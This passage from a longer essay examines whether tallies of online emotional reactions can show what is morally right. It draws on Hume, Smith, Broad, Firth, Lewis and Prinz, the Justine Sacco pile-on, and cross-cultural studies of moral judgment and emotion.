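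By this standard, a spectator would have to ask whether the situation called for that much anger before treating an angry post as a verdict on the act it describes. A program that counts angry posts skips this step. Harman also notes that Hume's theory leads toward utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most happiness overall, and that Smith's does not, because his spectators "do not just add up pleasures and pains". A sum of reactions therefore has no special authority on Smith's account. Smith compared the public to a court of first instance, from which a person can appeal to his own conscience and to a better-informed spectator.

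Private biases cancel out over thousands of comments only if people's errors are independent, and the same condition applies to jury votes. Where it holds, a defender of counting could argue that a large crowd corrects itself. Hume and Smith wanted each person to correct his own view, which could also remove a bias that the whole crowd shares.

### Theories on which responses settle the matter

Hume and Smith can both be read as saying that whether an act is right depends on how people would respond to it. Harman compares this to a theory of colour on which an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. A red object may look orange under yellow light, but that doesn't make it orange. Likewise, an act can seem hateful to biased or uninformed people and still be right. Harman concludes that such a theory should refer to the reactions people would have under good conditions,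 not the ones they happen to have.

On a cruder theory, a large enough online count could settle any moral question. Broad (1946), in *Some of the Main Problems of Ethics*, called this theory the Statistical Analysis. It says that to call an act right is to say that most people, or most members of some group, such as Englishmen, are disposed to feel favourably toward acts of that kind. Calling an act right would then be like saying "Jazz music is popular", which can be true even if the speaker hates jazz. But abolitionists who called slavery wrong weren't misreporting public opinion, so they can't have meant that most people disapproved of it.

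Broad had considered a more careful version the year before, in *Some Reflections on Moral-Sense Theories in Ethics* (1945). On that version, an act is wrong if any normal person in a normal state would feel moral disapproval when thinking about it. A person who is angry with the agent, jealous of him or afraid of him is not in a normal state, which would rule out many online comments.

The difficulty is defining "normal". If a normal person is by definition someone who disapproves of breaking promises, the theory can't fail, because anyone who disagrees is abnormal. Broad replied that people with unusual moral feelings are generally odd in other ways too, so the definition makes little practical difference. He gave no data for this, and it is least convincing for the most important cases, moral reformers, who also disapprove of things that most people around them do not.

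Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) set a much higher standard. It holds that an act is wrong if every ideal observer would react against it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, and is consistent and otherwise normal. Any verdict the theory gives holds for everyone, but it gives none if two ideal observers would react differently.

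No one who posts about a hot car comes close to this description. An online total could at best be a rough estimate of the ideal observer's reaction, and there is no ideal observer to check it against. Seeing how reactions change as readers learn more would be more useful. If people who have read the police report are consistently less angry than people who have seen only the photograph, the better-informed group's reaction is probably the better estimate.

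The American philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it. The ideal conditions require less than omniscience, since a person only has to imagine vividly what having the thing would be like.

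Suppose a man can't stop watching videos of strangers being humiliated but wishes he didn't enjoy them. The videos' view and like counts record his desire to watch, but not his wish to be rid of that desire. On Lewis's theory, the wish is the better guide to what he values.

Lewis also asked who "we" are. According to Nolan, the answer depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case a person who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself. So a researcher has to establish that people belong to the same "we" before adding up their reactions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this as a recurring problem for theories that define a value as whatever produces a certain response in us, because it is unclear what to say when only some of us have the response.

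A deeper worry is that these theories make morality depend on accidents of psychology. Broad observed that people might have liked castor oil and disliked sugar, and that castor oil would then have been nice. Similarly, if rightness depends on what people are disposed to approve, breaking promises would have tended to be right if people had approved of it. Lewis denied that his theory quite had this consequence, but admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

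### Prinz and the role of culture

The American philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts much of this. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he argues that an act's wrongness consists in people's disposition to feel certain emotions toward it. Because culture instils those emotions and cultures differ, he concludes that moral facts differ too. Davis (2012) also starts from emotions but rejects Prinz's relativism, drawing on research into attention and emotional awareness.

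Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out one of Prinz's supporting arguments, which is that moral judgments consist of emotions because emotions are both necessary and sufficient for them. This inference is doubtful, because two things can always occur together without being the same thing, as hearts and kidneys do in many animals. The claim that emotions are necessary is also disputed, as the case of the weary moderator suggested. But the argument is about what moral judgments consist of, so even if it fails, wrongness itself could still depend on what people are disposed to feel.

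Under Prinz's relativism, an angry comment can still be wrong. According to the blog Atheist Ethicist (2017), Prinz asks how a person would feel if they knew all the facts, had reflected on them, and were free from biases they would consider irrelevant. On this reading, even a relativist judges by corrected feelings, although each person's own standards determine what counts as a bias. A review of Prinz's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that relativism doesn't rule out moral debate or moral progress either.

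If Prinz is right, careful studies of Japanese blogs and Egyptian posts might reveal something about morality in each country, but averaging their results would not show how everyone should act.

Prinz (2015) argues in *Naturalizing Metaethics* that psychology can help decide what, if anything, makes moral judgments true, including whether relativism is correct. Data on people's emotional reactions might therefore help philosophers choose between his theory and Firth's, without showing that any particular act is wrong.

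### From what people feel to what they ought to do

The best-known objection to inferring right and wrong from feelings also goes back to Hume. In *Treatise of Human Nature, Book III, Part I*, he complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then, without explanation, move to statements about what ought to be. A conclusion containing "ought" can't follow by logic alone from premises containing only "is".

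Applied to a total, the argument would run as follows:

1. Most people who reacted to this act felt disgust.
2. Therefore the act is wrong.

The fact that most people find an act disgusting shows that it is wrong only if everything that disgusts most people is wrong. That premise is false. Many people feel disgust at the sight of surgery or an infected wound, but the nurse who cleans the wound is doing something good.

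In the 1920s, Albert Brogan described an early attempt to study ethics statistically in *Problems and Methods in Statistical Ethics*. He asked students at the University of Texas and other universities to rank sixteen bad practices from a list that students had drawn up. The rankings of large groups agreed almost perfectly, most often with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement. Men and women ranked the practices almost identically. Brogan called this an almost incredible degree of uniformity. He also pointed out that individuals agree less than groups do, since combining many rankings averages out their differences. All the students were in the United States.

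Despite this agreement, Brogan denied suggesting that the group's average judgment was a standard anyone should follow. He described his results as a map of "moral mediocrity", and said that some judgments might be more reasonable than the average and others less. His own data give a reason for that caution, since the students considered smoking, swearing, drinking and gambling worse when women did them than when men did. A program that turned their views into a moral guide would have included this double standard.

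Response-dependent theories such as Firth's offer a way around the is–ought objection. If "wrong" means that any ideal observer would react against the act, then facts about those reactions establish that it is wrong. Broad saw that such theories make ethics a branch of psychology. But they concern the reactions of ideal observers, so a count of actual people's reactions is not enough to show that an act is wrong.

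Shared anger could be evidence of wrongdoing without proving it, just as smoke is a good reason to look for a fire even though there may not be one. For this to be true, people must be angry more often when someone has done wrong than when nobody has.

### Why a cruel joke can be funny

Before treating a feeling as evidence, one has to ask what it is evidence of. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) distinguishes whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is morally right to feel it. Amusement fits a joke if the joke is funny. It may be wrong to laugh at a cruel joke, especially in front of its victim, but that doesn't make the joke unfunny. Inferring that it does is the moralistic fallacy. Similarly, a friend's success may be enviable even though a good friend wouldn't envy it.

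Ten thousand laughing-face reactions to a cruel joke may therefore be good evidence that it is funny, but they are not evidence that anyone should have told it. If a community disapproves of laughing at such jokes, its members may also hide their amusement, and the count will then understate how funny they found the joke.

The same problem affects the emotion lexicon from Hokkaido. Fear is an appropriate response to danger, and sadness to loss, whether or not anyone has done wrong. The sadness the program found around "to be fired" may reflect that losing a job is bad for the person who loses it, even when the employer had every right to dismiss him. Of the lexicon's ten classes, anger and shame are most closely connected with wrongdoing, but shame does not require it, since people can feel ashamed of being poor.

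Although anger usually presents its target as having done something wrong, we can't tell whether the anger fits without finding out whether a wrong took place, which is what we hoped to learn from the count. Broad added that an emotion can be out of proportion, as when someone is terrified of a slight danger. A crowd could be right that a driver did something wrong and still be far too angry about it.

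### Where shared feelings come from

A widely shared feeling that an act is wrong is weaker evidence if people would have that feeling whether or not the act was wrong. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made this argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Joshua Greene's brain scans had shown more activity in areas linked with emotion when people considered cases like pushing. Singer suggested that our ancestors evolved strong reactions to violence at close range because it was the only kind they knew, but evolved no such reaction to switching a trolley's track. He thought the difference between these ways of killing had no moral importance, and concluded that the intuition against pushing deserves little weight.

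Broad had given a more general explanation of this kind in 1945. Parents, nurses and schoolmasters train children to feel approval and disapproval. People learn to condemn acts that would destroy a society if they became common, and groups whose members condemned such acts were more likely to survive. Surviving societies would then share certain moral feelings, and each person would find them self-evidently correct. Broad gave this argument a good deal of weight.

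Whether such a history discredits a feeling depends on what one thinks morality is for. Hume would have welcomed much of Broad's explanation, because he thought people approve of honesty and justice because they are useful to society. A feeling that arose because it helped people to live together may be a good guide to what helps them do so. The history is more damaging where the same pressures favoured hostility to outsiders. That feeling could also be common to nearly every society, but it would benefit one group at another's expense.

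Singer's argument also needs a limit. Evolution probably explains why parents love their children, but hardly anyone concludes that parents should stop loving them. Singer relied on the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, and held that this judgment comes from reason rather than from our evolutionary past, but critics can ask how he knows that. If every moral judgment loses its authority once science can explain it, his own may lose its authority too.

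Large majorities have condemned conduct that harmed nobody, which is a more direct reason than evolution to be cautious about treating a widely shared feeling as moral evidence. When Gallup asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, 4% said yes. In 2021, 94% did.

Broad explained some of these errors with an idea borrowed from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He said that people sometimes mistake "quasi-moral repugnance" for a moral feeling, often about sexual practices they find abnormal. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. Someone revolted by it could sincerely report moral disapproval and be wrong about his own feeling, and a program analyzing his words would reproduce the mistake.

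### Shared feelings as fallible evidence

Shared feelings may still be useful as evidence. Scientific instruments also give false readings, and scientists respond by finding out when to trust them. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, proposed something similar for moral judgments in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgments, which people make when they are not upset or frightened and do not stand to gain. A person then looks for principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

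Singer objected that this method only makes our prejudices consistent, because the judgments it starts from may be products of evolution and culture. The usual reply is that we can consider scientific evidence about a judgment's origins when we reflect on it. A person who learns that his disgust at a mixed marriage comes from his upbringing, and who can find no harm in the marriage, has a reason to drop the judgment. Learning that his horror at torture also came from his upbringing would give him less reason to change his mind, because he could still point to the victim's pain.

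Rawls's method treats a shared feeling as one piece of evidence to weigh against others, and the weight can be expressed numerically. By Bayes's rule, the odds that an act was wrong, once we learn of an outcry, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(outcry | the act was wrong) / P(outcry | the act was not wrong)

Suppose that 90% of wrongful acts of some kind would cause an outcry, and so would 60% of innocent acts that look similar in a short clip. Someone who thought an act was equally likely to be wrongful or innocent should, after seeing an outcry, raise the probability that it was wrongful to only 60%. If just 10% of the innocent acts would cause an outcry, that probability should rise to 90%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often people are outraged by innocent conduct. A larger outcry adds little evidence if everyone is reacting to the same clip.

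Four conditions would make outrage at innocent conduct less common, and each has come up already in some form.

- The people reacting know the relevant facts. These include what the agent intended, because, as Broad noted, someone seen writing a cheque may be paying a debt, committing forgery, giving to charity or offering a bribe.
- They are impartial. They have nothing to gain from the verdict, and they would react in the same way if the agent belonged to their own side.
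- They are reacting to the act itself. Broad distinguished anger at a person for some fault from anger that has no such ground, and noted that people who simply dislike someone tend to invent faults that would justify the feeling.
- Their reaction is stable. It survives a night's sleep, new information and an honest look at where it came from.

Rawls had proposed a similar list in a 1951 paper on moral method. His list also included the condition that everyone concerned should have a fair chance to state their side. A reaction that met all these conditions could still be mistaken, but it would take a better argument to set it aside.

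### One pile-on

In December 2013 Justine Sacco, a public relations executive with about 170 Twitter followers, posted a joke before boarding a flight from London to Cape Town. She wrote that she hoped she wouldn't get AIDS in Africa, then added that she was only kidding, because she was white. During the eleven-hour flight, people posted tens of thousands of angry tweets, and a hashtag about whether she had landed yet trended worldwide. Her employer fired her. Jon Ronson told the story in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2015.

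The crowd had Sacco's exact words, so it was better informed than many online crowds, but it did not know what she had meant by them. She told Ronson that she had been making fun of the comfortable ignorance of Americans like herself. A reader may doubt this, or think the joke was offensive anyway, but most of the people condemning her had formed their view before she could answer.

The crowd was fairly impartial by Hume's standard, because hardly any of its members had met her or had money at stake. But some had another interest in the outcome. They wrote that they were looking forward to the moment when she would turn on her phone, and people who are enjoying a punishment have a motive not to look for anything that might excuse her.

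It is also unclear how much of the anger was about the woman's joke. Some was surely about racism in general or the indifference of rich countries to AIDS in Africa. Both deserve anger, but she was not responsible for either. A program that searched for anger near her name would have counted all of it against her.

Sam Biddle, the Gawker Media journalist who had brought Justine Sacco's tweet to a large audience, met her a year later and apologized publicly. His change of heart doesn't show what the other participants would think now, but it suggests that the number of angry reactions that day was not a good estimate of how many people would feel the same way on reflection.

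A limited judgment probably passes all four tests: a joke that appears to make light of African deaths will hurt people, and a considerate person wouldn't post it to strangers without context. The claims that Sacco was a racist and deserved to lose her job need much more support than the outcry provided. The number of angry tweets also doesn't measure how bad the joke was. If ten thousand people are each appropriately irritated by a tasteless remark, their combined reaction will still be larger than the reaction to a serious crime that only fifty people hear about.

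### Which kind of universality the data could support

The theories differ in what they would let a researcher conclude from even a very good collection of reactions.

| Theory | Sense of "universal" that the data could support | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Analysis | Universally shared, which on this theory also settles what is right | A representative sample of humanity |
| Hume | Universally shared, as the basis of a morality for everyone | Reactions of people with no private stake who know the same facts |
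| Smith | Universal on reflection | Reactions of people who have imagined themselves in the agent's situation |
| Firth | Universally valid, if all ideal observers would agree | Signs that people converge as they become better informed and more impartial |
| Lewis | Universal on reflection, but only for whoever "we" are | What people would want to want after vivid imagining |
| Prinz | Universally shared at most, where cultures happen to coincide | Separate results for each culture |

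Someone who thinks wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's feelings would reject all six theories, but could still treat agreement among informed and impartial people as some evidence of what is right or wrong.

A single snapshot of posts provides little of the information listed in the table. Researchers could learn more by showing people in Cairo, São Paulo and Stockholm the same short clip, recording their reactions, then giving everyone the full story and asking again a week later. If Hume was right about human nature, the three groups' reactions should become more alike as people learn the facts and set aside their private interests. On Prinz's view, some differences should remain even among people who know everything relevant, because they grew up learning to feel differently about the same act.

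## Which emotional and moral reactions people share across cultures, and which differ

Psychologists and anthropologists have compared moral judgments and emotions in many more places than Cairo, São Paulo and Stockholm, but they have seldom tracked how people's reactions change as they learn the facts. Their results can look contradictory, because some researchers find the same moral rules in every society they study, while others find disagreement even on basic questions, such as whether an honest mistake excuses a man who poisons a well.

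### Seven rules in 60 societies

One of the broadest recent arguments for a shared core rests on morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules solve problems that arise when people could all gain by cooperating. Two herders who want the same pasture both lose if they fight over it. They can avoid the fight by accepting that whoever was there first may keep it, so respect for other people's property is useful wherever people have things worth taking. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, derived six more rules from similar arguments: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, and divide disputed goods fairly. They predicted that people in every society would consider all seven kinds of behaviour good.

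To test this, the researchers used a standard sample of 60 societies, from six regions of the world, in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. At least one trained anthropologist with a working knowledge of the language had spent more than a year in each of the 60. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements through discussion.

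"Is It Good to Cooperate?" examined ethnographic records from 60 societies to see how people judged seven cooperative behaviours, such as helping kin and respecting others' property. The behaviour counted as good in 961 of 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone, though seven other paragraphs in the Chuuk records approved of respecting property.

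This is good evidence that very different societies do not treat helping relatives or repaying favours as wrong. The near-perfect figure is partly due to the method, though, because the readers could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The archive also had many gaps, with evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven rules per society. Curry and colleagues attribute many of these gaps to thin records, since societies with more text had evidence for more rules (a correlation of 0.43). That is plausible, but the evidence for fairness as a universal rule still comes from only 17 paragraphs about nine societies.

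Some of the rules are also broad enough to cover opposite conduct. Reciprocity included returning favours, taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologizes, so a society that demands revenge and one that praises mercy would both count as supporting it. Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies, but they differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people.

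In a comment printed with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people make moral judgments about many things besides cooperation, including the treatment of corpses and almost everything to do with sex. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules probably serve cooperation, but agreed that this had yet to be shown. Until it is, the seven rules are little help in understanding a post that expresses disgust at a stranger's sex life.

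### A machine reading of 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, automated it with a dictionary of words and phrases for each rule, such as *clan* for family, *fealty* for deference and *split the difference* for fairness. They expanded the lists with a lexical database and removed its mistakes, such as the synonyms for male genitalia it returned for *member*. A program then calculated the share of words from each list in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies, 196 of them new.

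The table gives the share of societies in which each method found each rule. The machine version of bravery also included generosity.

| Rule | Human readers, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, 196 new societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
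| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |

The program flags too many paragraphs. Human readers had marked 138 of 2,436 test paragraphs as praising help for family. The program flagged 110 of these but also 469 others, so fewer than one in five of the paragraphs it flagged were correct. It matched the readers' judgments on about 80% of the paragraphs, whereas a program that never flagged anything would have matched them on 94%. It does detect something real, since each word list predicted its own rule better than the other six lists did. Alfano and colleagues also argue that the program probably errs to a similar degree in the new societies, where the word counts were similar, so the true figures there should resemble those for the original 60.

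A more basic limit is that the program can't tell whether a passage praises helping one's family or condemns it. The figures for the 256 societies therefore show only that anthropologists mention these subjects nearly everywhere. The evidence that people nearly everywhere *approve* of the seven behaviours still comes mainly from the earlier 60 societies.

Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages themselves and found several that don't fit neatly. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Pashtun adults admire a young man's daring theft and encourage children to steal. Two anthropologists contradict each other about the Navajo. One reports that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid, and the other that they recognize no moral obligation to return a favour. The anthropologists may have spoken to different people or asked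 different questions, but a reader of the archive can't tell.

*Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, lists similar problems in research that relies on such archives, including missing data, unrepresentative samples of societies and outdated coding schemes. Online posts have one advantage, which is that they come directly from the people whose morals are being studied. An ethnography gives an outsider's account, usually in English, and tends to describe a society as a whole, which hides disagreements between its young and old or its rich and poor.

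### The same videos in English and Japanese

Ethnographies contain little about how strongly people feel. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) measured feelings by showing people 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. The viewers, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, filmed their own faces, making 45,231 recordings. They also chose which of 34 emotions each video made them feel and rated how strongly they felt each one from 1 to 100.

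To find how many distinct feelings the two groups of viewers shared, Cowen and colleagues compared the average ratings of the same videos in English (X) and Japanese (Y). They looked for the weighting *a* of the emotions that maximized the covariance of X*a* and Y*a*, then for further weightings at right angles to those already found. If people in both countries had felt joy exactly when they felt amusement, the two emotions would have merged into one dimension. The method found 21 separate dimensions, including anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement and relief.

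After correction for differences between individuals, the English and Japanese ratings of amusement, fear and sadness correlated above 0.9. The correlation was lower for ratings of how pleasant the experience was (0.74) and near zero for ratings of how stirring it was (−0.07). People agreed more on these specific emotions than on whether the experience was positive or negative, which is a problem for programs that sort feelings into those two categories, as the Hokkaido group's did to produce a verdict.

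The list of shared feelings includes anger and disgust but leaves out other moral emotions such as shame and guilt, perhaps because videos of strangers rarely make viewers feel guilty.

The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, and the Japanese one had only 61. All of them had webcams and took paid surveys online, so they probably have more in common with each other than English and Japanese speakers in general do. The results may therefore overstate the similarity between cultures.

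In a much wider comparison, published in *Science* in 2019, Joshua Jackson and colleagues searched 2,474 languages for words that cover two emotions. Persian, for example, has a word that means both grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in Dagestan, has one that means both grief and anxiety. If many languages in a family use a single word for two feelings, their speakers probably see the two as related.

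In every language family, the words separated pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones and calm feelings from agitated ones, but the families differed in other ways. Anger was close to envy in the languages of the north-east Caucasus, but closer to hate and pride in the Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Hawaiian. This is consistent with the results from the videos, because everyone can distinguish pleasant from unpleasant and still disagree about which videos are pleasant.

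Differences between language families make it risky to translate an emotion lexicon word by word, since the nearest equivalent of *angry* may also cover envy. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *From Text to Thought*, point out that little research has dealt with this problem. About 5% of people speak English as their first language, but English speakers probably account for more than 99% of the language analysis published in psychology journals.

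### Wrongs that happen far away

One finding about how moral reactions vary is itself nearly universal. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, read seven short stories to 237 adults from villages in the Amazon region, Fiji, Indonesia, Melanesia and Ukraine, and from Californian cities. In the stories, a man does something plainly harmful or unjust, such as stealing a stranger's money, beating his wife without provocation or raping a woman he doesn't know.

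At first, an average of 95% of participants rated each act "bad" or "extremely bad". The researchers then asked how bad the act would be if a respected authority had said that it was not bad, if it had happened long ago, and if it had happened far away in another society. People still thought the acts were wrong, but distance in time and distance in space softened their judgments in all seven societies. The authority's opinion clearly softened them in four, with weaker trends in the same direction in the other three. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings a great deal and the Fijian villagers only slightly, while the Californians fell in between.

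Fessler and colleagues call this moral parochialism and explain it by evolution. People who condemn a neighbour can protect their own reputation and deter the neighbour from doing it again, while condemning a stranger on another continent does neither.

Another possible explanation is that some participants reported what people in the distant place would think. Fessler and colleagues doubt this, partly because people tend to romanticize the past, which should have made old crimes look worse. They also asked the three follow-up questions in the same order every time, and people who hear a question repeated may assume their answer should change. The samples were also small, with 30 to 49 people per society. However, a later comparison of Seoul and Los Angeles, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, found the same pattern at roughly equal levels in both cities, even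 though Koreans tended to explain wrongdoing by the situation and Americans by the wrongdoer's character.

Online, this shared tendency would produce different reactions to the same post. A photograph of a dog in a hot car in Ohio shows a wrong that is local for people in Ohio but distant for people in Jakarta. If both groups are equally parochial, the Ohioans will be angrier, and a researcher who compares their posts could easily conclude that Americans care more about dogs. To test that conclusion, the researcher would also need to compare the two groups' reactions to a similar photograph from Jakarta.

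### Honest mistakes

In American and European law, it usually matters whether someone meant to do harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, tested whether people everywhere think this way. They presented stories to people in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and in two Western ones. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. In another, he puts insecticide into the local water supply, either knowing it is poison or believing it is harmless.

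People in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse. People in most of the other societies did not, and in some societies they judged a man who poisoned water by mistake to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as one who did it knowingly. Barrett and colleagues suggested that the pattern in industrialized societies may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than a built-in feature of moral judgment.

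Barrett and Saxe (2021), one of whom worked on the study, argue in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that its results don't show that some cultures ignore intentions. Every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence, as an excuse. How people judged an act depended more on the combination of story and society than on any general tendency in a society to weigh intentions. In Madagascar, for example, many people believe that incest ruins crops and kills children whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people accept an apology and repayment from someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, and call a village assembly if he did it on purpose.

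Responsibility can also extend beyond the person who acted. Barrett and Saxe cite a search of ethnographies that found evidence of collective guilt, usually a family answering for what one member did, in 45 of the 71 societies with usable information. Where people think like this, an angry comment about a man's brother may be a moral judgment, though a reader in Los Angeles would probably see it as just an insult.

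Some finer distinctions do recur, at least across large societies. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, which compared Russian and Western participants, found that both groups consider harm worse when it results from action rather than omission, when it involves physical contact, and when someone uses the victim as a means to an end. Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley has all three features. The intuition against this, which Peter Singer wanted to discount, is therefore not only Western, although he could reply that Russians and Westerners share the same evolutionary past.

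### Harmless acts that offend

The researchers chose most of those stories because someone gets hurt. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias instead told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about acts that offend people but harm nobody. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a woman cleans her toilet with a flag.

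Students at elite universities mostly considered such acts a matter of convention or personal preference, but most other participants, especially in Brazil, called them morally wrong. Social class mattered more than which city people lived in, so comparing two national averages would have missed the larger difference.

Among the people who condemned the acts, feelings predicted the moral judgment better than beliefs about harm did. The students could find a story disgusting and still say the family had done nothing wrong. Disgusted posts about the dog would therefore be a fair guide to moral opinion in a poor district of Recife but an unreliable one on an elite campus, even if every writer felt the same disgust.

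Haidt later developed moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere have several kinds of moral concern and that cultures rank them differently. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Separate and unequal*, a paper from January 2026, the current version has six because it splits fairness into treating people equally and rewarding them in proportion to what they contribute. Unlike morality-as-cooperation, the theory includes purity, so it can explain why someone might condemn a harmless meal. It does not treat bravery or property as separate concerns.

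Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, review evidence that includes a large comparison in which participants from South, East and South-East Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than those from North America, Britain and Western Europe. But the participants answered online and may not be typical of their countries. Critics also object to using one questionnaire everywhere. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries*, a 2024 article, argues that researchers guided by theories like the one behind this questionnaire look for common patterns and lose sight of local moral ideas. Researchers who ask only about five moral foundations can learn how people rank those five but will miss any others that the questionnaire's designers never thought of.

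### How people can share rules and still disagree

Most of these results are compatible. People across cultures agree most on general questions, such as whether it is good to help one's family or return a favour. They agree less on whom a rule protects, what breaks it, or which of two conflicting rules to follow.

People can share a moral rule but disagree about whom it protects. The instructions to Curry's coders described respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least", and in one of the passages that Alfano and colleagues found, the Bedouin regard taking an enemy's cattle as an exploit to be proud of. A Bedouin herder and a Swiss farmer can both believe that theft is wrong and disagree about whether a particular raid was theft. People everywhere draw such lines between their own group and others. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*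 reports that the tendency to cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners was about equally strong in all the countries studied. Because people in each country favour their own compatriots, this shared tendency will lead them to opposing judgments about a border dispute.

People who favour fairness can still disagree about what violates it, even within a single experiment. In another comment on Curry's paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described a game in which one player did three times as much work as the other before they split the earnings. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

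The ranking of rules is the hardest to see in the data, because Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a society approved of each behaviour, not how much. Suppose one society values family loyalty above obedience to the law, and another does the reverse. Both approve of both rules, so the study would record perfect agreement. But if a man learns that his father has stolen a sheep, the first society will want him to keep quiet and the second will want him to report it. People can disagree about the ranking even within one tradition. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the paper, noted that Confucius considered this very case and sided with the silent son, while the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right over his father.

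Curry and colleagues had the impression from their reading that societies ranked the rules differently, with some putting family ahead of group and others putting group ahead of family. They also summarize a study by Schwartz in which students and teachers in 20 countries rated 56 values. Tradition and conformity mattered more in communal societies, while self-direction and universalism (Schwartz's term for concern for all people and for nature) mattered more in societies built on contracts.

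### A marriage that the father forbids

An example shows how these differences would look online. Suppose a 24-year-old woman marries a man her father rejected. Her father stops speaking to her, and she writes about it on a forum.

Alfano and colleagues quote an anthropologist's description from the 1960s of a Palestinian village where obeying one's parents was a religious duty and disobeying them was a sin. They read this duty as a combination of two of the seven rules, helping family and deferring to superiors. Many villagers would probably have felt that the daughter had wronged her father and brought shame on her relatives. Some would have felt sorry for her, or thought that the father's reasons were bad.

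On an American forum, most commenters would probably be angry with the father. Bentahila and colleagues report that people in Western countries more often justify moral judgments by appealing to individual rights and freedom, an approach the anthropologist Richard Shweder called the ethics of autonomy. Americans value family too, and the same commenters might be angry with the daughter if she had refused to visit her father in hospital. They think a duty to one's parents includes caring for them when they are ill but not letting them choose one's husband.

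Suppose a program finds that 60 of 100 comments from each place are angry. Most of the angry villagers blame the daughter and most of the angry Americans blame the father, but the program counts only anger, so it reports that people in two very different cultures agree that something wrong has happened. A better program would record the target of each comment and find the disagreement. It would still miss the shared belief that family members owe each other something, because hardly anyone would bother to write that down.

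The case also shows the danger of assuming that everyone in a culture shares one opinion. The description of the village is about sixty years old, and a young woman in Ramallah today may have more in common with the American commenters than with her grandparents. And many Americans grew up in families that expect a say in whom they marry.

### Equal counts of anger

Even when two groups blame the same person, the number of angry words each group uses may not show which is angrier. Cultures have different expectations about when to show a feeling and how strongly, which psychologists call *display rules*, so one person may shout while another who is just as angry goes quiet.

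Cowen and colleagues found signs of this in their recordings. They trained a statistical model to predict feelings from faces in the United States, but it did worse on Japanese faces. The expressions were similar, but those for joy, disgust and many other emotions were much less intense in Japan. When the researchers measured each face against the average for its own country, the predictions improved greatly. The true difference may be larger, because they had told everyone to react expressively after some people in a pilot study said they had held back. The raters who labelled the faces were in the United States and may have missed things a Japanese viewer would notice.

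In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Tiffany Hsu, Jeanne Tsai and colleagues compared 55,867 tweets by 1,888 users in the United States with 63,863 tweets by 1,825 users in Japan. American users mainly posted positive content, and Japanese users mainly posted calm content. Both patterns match earlier findings about the feelings each culture prizes. Anger goes against the norm in both countries, in the United States because it isn't positive and in Japan because it isn't calm.

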